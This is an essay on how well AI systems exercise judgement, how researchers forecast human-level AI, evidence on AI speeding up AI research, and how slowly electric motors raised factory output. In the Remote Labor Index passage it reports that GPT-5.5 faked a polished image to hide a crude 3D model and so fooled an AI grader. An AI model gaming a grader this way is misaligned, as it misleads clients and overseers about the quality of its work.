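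Some of the failures look like failures of judgement. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information in a chart. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

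The finding that no model passed any task is slightly weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to get it right on the first try in most cases, and Epoch now partly automates that work. When a test loses its easiest tasks this way, models will keep failing it for some time after AI has become useful.

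The 17-point gap between the two leading models is probably more informative, since they roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI ability. The index doesn't fully capture what makes a model good at this work. But the trial can't show whether the missing quality is judgement, because the tasks also differ from ordinary benchmarks in length, the tools they need and how much background a model must gather.

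### The same code, graded twice

METR has run something close to the ideal comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests on the code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had people grade such solutions as well. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes by five AI models. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

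The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 per cent. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

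Task length can't explain this gap, because both grades are for the same work. The problems were also small, and the human solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. This seems to me the best available evidence that passing a stated test and producing something an expert wants are different abilities.

Judgement explains only part of the difference. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests would have caught those. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is closer to a failure of judgement. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR expects better prompting could solve many of the problems.

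The gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers may not last. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and it improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly by writing better-quality code. METR found that acceptance was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But when it counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to support a forecast.

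### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance work to a standard a paying client would accept. It has 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took people more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each AI submission with a professional's.

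When the index came out in 2025, the best AI agent completed six of the projects, or 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had completed 38, or 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise came from a better set-up. Each agent could use more than 30 professional programs, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 a project, and a separate AI critic reviewed the work and sent it back for revision.

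Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. This is further evidence that length isn't the main obstacle outside programming, but it doesn't show that judgement is. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and play-testing a fast video game as examples of work that is quick for a skilled person but still out of reach for AI. These tasks depend more on good hearing and fast reactions than on judgement about what matters. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6 per cent of early failures on the index were below professional quality and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed. Errors of the second kind, such as leaving out half the files, are hardly errors of judgement.

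AI does much better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks, such as reports, slides and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's version with a professional's. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.2 model had matched or beaten the professional in 70.9 per cent of comparisons. The same model completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

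Judgement can't account for most of that difference, because in both tests someone else has already decided what to make. The difference probably has more to do with the gap between writing a document and producing a finished animation or 3D model. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that both tests use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole job.

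AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work, makes it harder to find what matters. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but fully solved only 3 per cent of the tasks. Weaker models missed whole files. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, and that a busy manager might also miss.

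### Forecasting contests

Machines' recent improvement at forecasting challenges the view that they lack judgement. Estimating whether a government will fall by March, for example, requires deciding which facts matter, how far to trust a rumour and when to stop reading. No rule covers these decisions, and machines were poor at them until recently.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus had 173 bots answering 297 scored questions about events in the next few months. For a yes-or-no question, the comparison works roughly like this:

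bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots gave an event 60 per cent, the professionals gave it 73 per cent and it happened, the bots would score about −20. That was their average in the second quarter of 2025, and it was worse than the −11.3 they had scored the previous summer. Then the gap nearly vanished. The bots averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of −0.26 is like saying 60 per cent when the professionals say 60.2, and it is well within the range of chance.

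The best people are still slightly ahead of the best single bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer comparison. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines, people took the top two places in the spring and an AI came third, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the next cup AI systems came first and second, AFP reported in October. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate test. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.)

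Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that language models haven't equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. The company has an obvious interest in human forecasters doing better, but it is right that the questions are short-term, and nobody yet knows how well the models would do at ten-year forecasts.

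Forecasting requires weighing evidence without a rule, which is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by judgement, and machines now do it about as well as professionals. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would reasonably call this prediction, because Metaculus chooses the questions and the scoring rule, so the bots never have to decide what is worth forecasting. Playing a game also takes judgement, and the result is scored. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

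A sceptic can still argue that judgement is harder to reproduce when nobody can score the decisions. Forecasting offers a way to test this, because some forecasts are harder to score than others. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens, and nobody can score it if the condition never comes true. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts there think the models have improved but still trail the best superforecasters. Causal questions, such as whether a policy would itself harm the economy, are even harder to score, because nobody can rerun history without the policy. The institute is trying to address this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position,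 change one thing and see what happens.

Neither people nor machines have been good at forecasting AI. Alexander notes that earlier in the summer top human and machine forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, but it solved one in September.

### Scarce feedback or general ability

One explanation is that judgement comes from feedback, which is slow and scarce for the most important decisions. A bot in the spring Metaculus contest got 297 results within about five months. A research director who finishes three projects a year would need 99 years to get as many. Each result would also be harder to learn from, since a good project can fail through bad luck and nobody sees how the rejected projects would have turned out. A company could pool the records of 1,000 directors and have 3,000 results a year, but those records rarely include what each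 director knew at the time or which alternatives they considered. On this view, AI will keep improving quickly at tasks that can be scored, and its judgement will lag well behind.

Other people expect judgement to improve as models become generally more capable, with help from expert graders. An experienced researcher can read a proposal and give an opinion in an hour, instead of waiting a year for the result. A model trained on enough of these opinions should learn to make similar judgements. It would also learn the experts' mistakes, but AI can reach human level without having better judgement than the experts.

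Expert grades are expensive to use because experts disagree. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 per cent of changes that their own projects had already accepted. If each grader were right 68 per cent of the time, and graders made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of five would be right 81 per cent of the time but would cost five times as much as a single grade.

AI graders are cheaper than human graders, but so far they are easier to fool. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. It then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent, so people must have rejected at least 65 per cent of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was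 crude. A grader has to inspect the 3D file to catch this. The AI grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so developers could use it to tell better work from worse even though it accepted too many projects.

The record since 2025 favours the view that judgement can be trained. Forecasting bots caught up with professionals within a year, success on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold, and code quality improved from one Claude model to the next. I'm less convinced that general ability alone is enough. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model rose from 65 to 82 per cent between October and November while OpenAI's stayed at 65, although the newer models tie on the general index. That gap looks more like a difference in what the two companies trained for than in general ability.

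### Research taste

Researchers use the phrase "research taste" to mean a sense of which questions are worth asking, which experiments will be informative and which surprising results are probably errors. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the missing answers was a failure of research taste.

Researchers with good taste in ideas need fewer experiments. If a share q of the ideas a researcher tests turn out to work, the researcher needs 1/q experiments on average for each success. That means ten experiments if one idea in ten works, and fifty if one in fifty does. At $1,000 an experiment, the difference is $40,000 per success, which an AI company would willingly pay to have thousands of tireless researchers with poor taste. At $10 million an experiment, the difference is $400 million. Computation can therefore make up for poor taste when ideas are cheap to test, but not when each test is a large training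 run.

The dispute over judgement matters most in AI research, because AI with good judgement could direct the research that improves AI, including research on judgement. If AI lacked it, people would still have to choose what to research, however fast AI did the work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test, InnovationEval, in which models try to discover a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of its gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

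The comparison is harsh, since Epoch picked a human idea that had already worked. Most human researchers who try to improve training don't find anything as good. The comparison also uses only one method. The 15 per cent would be much more informative if we knew how far a group of capable researchers got with the same problem and budget.

A fairer experiment would collect 300 research proposals, have models and experienced researchers rank them, and then run every one, including the ones everybody disliked. At $1,000 each, this would cost $300,000, which is very little for a leading AI company. If successive models kept getting better at tasks with automatic scores but no better at picking the proposals that worked, that would support the view that judgement depends on scarce feedback. If each new model picked better than the last without any training on such choices, that would suggest general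 ability is enough for good judgement. If training on experts' rankings in one field also improved a model's choices in fields the experts had never graded, developers could teach judgement without waiting years for results. Testing $1,000 proposals would still provide little evidence about the judgement needed to choose a ten-year programme, which even human experts have had very few chances to learn.

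## How forecasters turn difficulty into dates

Nobody has yet measured how hard judgement is to reproduce, but people who plan around human-level AI still want to know when it will arrive. Forecasters estimate a date by asking experts, extending a trend, or working out what a task requires and when developers will have it. Each method assumes something about how hard the problem is, and that assumption usually affects the date more than the arithmetic does.

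### Asking experts

In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and Erdil treats his method as a form of extrapolation. Its appeal is that the experts had seen those 20 years for themselves. Suppose an expert answers 10 per cent. At the same pace, the other 90 per cent will take

20 × 90/10 = 180 years

If the expert answers 5 per cent, it will take 380 years, and nobody can measure the difference between 5 per cent and 10.

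The method also assumes a constant pace. If the field covered 10 per cent of the distance while its pace doubled every decade, and the doubling continued, it would cover the rest in about 30 years. A forecaster who assumed a constant pace would predict a date about 150 years too late, even if the expert's estimate of past progress were exactly right.

Most surveys ask directly for a date. In 2016 AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In a 2022 survey the date was almost the same, 2060. It moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, whose respondents also gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027. ChatGPT had come out between the last two surveys. A 13-year change in one year suggests that the earlier dates were little more than general impressions.

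Wording affects forecasts in other ways besides the 69-year gap between "tasks" and "occupations". Researchers tend to give later forecasts when asked for the probability by a certain year than when asked for the year in which the probability reaches a certain level, even though both questions are about the same belief.

In a later survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations 21 months after the survey. This is a good reason to doubt that AI researchers know how fast AI will improve. It doesn't show that their other dates are equally wrong,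 because proofs are unusually easy to check.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters can extend a trend without a view on why a task is hard, as long as they assume that future difficulties will slow developers no more than past ones did.

Forecasters of human-level AI rely most on the trend in time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's January 2026 figures that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of developers' computation, because a company can raise that fraction from 1 to 50 per cent only once. Even with the slowdown, its median forecast is three years to AGI.

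The forecast date depends more on how fast the trend moves than on where it has to end. According to Todd, the best 80 per cent horizon had reached about three hours by April 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.4 doublings away. AI reaches a working year in mid-2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in the summer of 2030 if each takes five and a half. Requiring three years of work instead of one adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

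The doublings may also get quicker. Cotra points out that almost no task is a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long. Most year-long software projects are bundles of shorter tasks that a team divides up. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the others and hand out the pieces, and together they could take on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because people benefit from knowing the whole project. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that knowledge might itself take two months.

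### Working out what a task requires

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI already does with some competence. He objects to using it for tasks AI can't yet do, or does very badly. Benchmark scores near zero give a forecaster almost no trend to extend, and a straight line drawn through them may put success centuries away.

Forecasting in a straight line from the Remote Labor Index, published after Hanson wrote, repeats his mistake of assuming a constant pace, but uses a benchmark instead of an expert's estimate. In 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the index's freelance projects. At that pace the remaining 97.5 per cent would take another 117 years, which seems to support Hanson. But by July 2026 the best agent was completing 15.8 per cent.

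Erdil also thinks that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it can't yet do, so people who picture a cheaper version of today's systems will expect too little even if they get the trend right. His example is the book *Prediction Machines*, which treated machine learning as an advance in statistical prediction shortly before developers turned to systems that generate text and images. For tasks AI can't yet do, he would look instead at the computation, data and algorithms they need, using the human brain as a guide.

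But this method also involves extrapolation. Erdil estimated a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he considered too low, by assuming that developers' cumulative computation would grow 1,000-fold by then. Reasoning from requirements may show that a task is feasible without giving much idea of when it will be achieved, because nobody knows how long it takes to find an algorithm. The biological anchors show that a forecast based on requirements can also predict a date that is far too late if one of its growth rates is wrong.

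His comparison also favours requirements over trends, because the economists he criticises extrapolated from a list of the things AI could do rather than from a rate of improvement. Forecasters who extrapolated from a rate have done much better, and their dates are now earlier than his. A sensible forecaster would probably use requirements to look for obstacles, then use a trend once systems score well above zero.

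### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Its later forecasts come from a mathematical model combined with the authors' own judgement. They concern three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
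- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than human-level AI.

The model's date for the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute it would take. Nobody can observe that amount, so the group extrapolates something measurable, at first the time horizon, to the level an Automated Coder would have. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this method serviceable but say it has huge weaknesses, because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to indicate an Automated Coder, or whether any would.

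They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extend the amount above 1:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and a forecast date of May 2028.

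The present uplift is the least well-supported number. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. Starting from 1.2 delays the forecast date by a year, to May 2029, while starting from 4 brings it forward to September 2027. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample and the questions had problems, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers about this are hard to get.

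The group also tracks revenue, since customers probably pay more for more capable AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could occur without any company growing faster than before, because the total grows faster as the fastest-growing company's share of it rises. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold when they start at the same size and 8.4-fold when Anthropic starts three times as large.

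Forecasts based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three measures rise when coding agents improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### How AI research could feed on itself

The model also includes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, because even a company with unlimited free programmers would still have to make those choices. The better AI's research taste becomes, the more it speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

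Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled this process for years, divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop's strength decides what happens next. Suppose each gain in ability leads to another gain 80 per cent as large, with no extra computation. The gains shrink, and together they add up to

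1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

times the first one. If each gain leads to another 120 per cent as large, they keep growing until something else stops them. Forecasters call the second case an intelligence explosion.

Computation is the likeliest obstacle, because researchers need it for experiments. If research effort depended equally on labour and computation, so that

effort = √(labour × computation)

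then raising effort by a factor of 1.7 with the same computation would take 1.7², or 2.9, times the labour. A given increase in the pace of progress is therefore evidence of a much larger increase in what AI contributes. The same formula also means that adding labour alone becomes less and less useful. In August the forecasters made very fast take-offs less likely in their model, by having it allow for the training a company must do before it benefits from a better algorithm.

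### From late 2029 to 2027

The table shows how the median dates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have moved. The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
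| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The last change is larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder. In August Lifland gave a 50 per cent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, and a 10 per cent chance that it would take until after October 2070. Less than three months later, he and all his co-authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

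The early-2026 change came about because METR's new test showed faster growth, new models stayed on the fast trend, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The November change came mostly from a single METR report, from which the group calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent.

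The group then made new forecasts in several ways. Extending the growth in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is done by AI gave late 2027, and extending the speed-up reported by staff gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the old model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

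There are reasons to doubt that filter. It discards more than 96 per cent of the runs of even the most aggressive version, and the few it keeps have unusual assumptions. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September 2026. That may be too generous, because models' best attempts in Epoch AI's test of research ideas achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the filtered model gave later dates. The forecasters say they don't yet know why their model was wrong, so it isn't a good basis for forecasts precise to the month.

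All these forecasts also assume that nobody will slow AI down on purpose, which may be wrong. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report, which changed many minds, came out on 5 November. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the work. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

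METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

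METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It is the step that matters most for forecasts, because a speed-up caused by AI can feed on itself, while one caused by a larger budget can't. If a is the new pace relative to the old and s is AI's share of the increase, the pace due to AI is

1 + s × (a − 1)

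With a at 1.9 and s at 0.8, this comes to 1.72, close to the AI Futures Project's figure. But METR got only 1.4 for a when it included all developers' models. The gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. With a at 1.4, the pace due to AI would be 1.32. That is only slightly above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

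The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-off jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump from building a larger model won't recur every few months. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a jump with no change in pace, but they don't rule out a jump with a smaller change in pace.

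Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so to withhold information that could help its competitors move faster. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain.

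Even so, METR's report is probably the best evidence available on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

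In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, because it is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. Progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of computation stopping it, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But he always thought a shortage was more likely to matter later, and the report can't show whether it will.

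### What Google and OpenAI found

Google reached a different conclusion about its own research a few weeks before METR's report. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report for the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some components of research, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google's production code but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate.

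AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. If programming takes 30 per cent of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes programming ten times faster, development takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 times as long. That makes it 1.37 times as fast, and even instant programming would raise this only to 1.43.

At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, and the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help is compatible with the October report, which had already found some automation, and things may also have changed since then. But for now the October finding deserves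 more weight, because Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview rather than reporting a measurement, and frequent releases don't show that each model improves on the last by as much as before.

OpenAI's evidence falls somewhere between the two. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It reported that its staff were writing more code and running more experiments, but expected overall progress to lag behind those measures. People still chose the priorities and judged the results.

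OpenAI's November figures show how uneven the agents are. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. In the same month, METR estimated that recent models could do about half of its test tasks that were around 40 hours long. On OpenAI's real work, the task length at which agents succeed half the time therefore seems to be less than a tenth of that.

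Naam concludes from such gaps that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are badly misleading. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published comparable detail. So Anthropic may be further ahead, which would reconcile all three companies' findings. The most dramatic forecasts would then depend on the company whose evidence is hardest for outsiders to check.

### How recent forecasts have done

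Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters underestimated it the most, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

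| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

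Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Near the bottom of a scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can climb quickly.

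*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, forecasting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. By August they put overall progress at 70 to 90 per cent of that pace. *AI 2027* is still one of the most accurate forecasts, and it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

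### Whether to correct the next forecast

The number of misses in this record is a poor guide to whether the next forecast will also be too late and whether every date should be moved earlier. Of the five formal forecasts Todd scored for himself, three fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow. Two misses would both be in the same direction half the time by chance. The record across all the forecasters is stronger evidence, but many of their errors probably have one cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they aren't independent evidence.

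A forecaster who has already corrected for the cause of past errors shouldn't correct for it again. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings of some measure to reach a goal. At seven months per doubling, the forecast would be 70 months. If doublings now take four months, it should be 40. A forecaster who then cuts the 40 months by the same proportion, because past forecasts were too slow, gets 23. That is right only if the doubling time falls again, to 2.3 months, and past errors don't show that it will. Todd says that he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

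Cotra's experience shows how easily forecasters can overcorrect. In January she forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and in March she replaced that with a guess of more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate for recent models was about 40 hours. Newer models may do better, and METR has changed its tasks, but so far her January forecast has been closer.

The AI Futures Project has even less reason to add a general correction, since its scenario predicted faster progress than occurred and its November dates already include the latest acceleration. The researchers who expected a mathematical breakthrough in 2054 clearly should move their dates earlier, at least for tasks that a computer can check. The record gives no reason to change forecasts about the economy, because Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on output or employment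 by now.

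## How long past technologies took to change the economy

Earlier technologies suggest why AI has had little effect on output so far. Electric motors and computers both worked well for decades before economists could find much sign of them in figures for the whole economy. A rough formula accounts for the delay:

rise in total output = share of production that uses the technology × gain where people use it

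A new machine's effect on total output depends on the share of factories that use it and how much it raises their output, and both start small. If 5 per cent of factories adopt a machine that raises their output by 10 per cent, total output rises by 0.5 per cent. Over 20 years, that is 0.025 per cent a year, which is too small to detect in economic statistics. If 80 per cent of factories later use the machine and have learned to raise their output by 50 per cent with it, total output is 40 per cent higher than without the machine.

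### The electric factory

In his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economist Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of a technology that was slow to change the economy. He used the example again in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

Before electricity, a typical factory ran on one steam engine or water wheel, which turned steel shafts along the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, the shafts and belts kept turning even when only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

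Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, and manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Electric motors then spread slowly. In the table, the share for 1889 comes from David and the rest from Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of American factory power | Growth in factory output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
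| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 27% |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

The first factory owners to buy electric motors gained little because they only replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill, one motor might drive more than a thousand looms. The switch saved some coal, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs.

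In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, for example, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine, which became the usual method only in the 1920s. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings with room for cranes. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, found from manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

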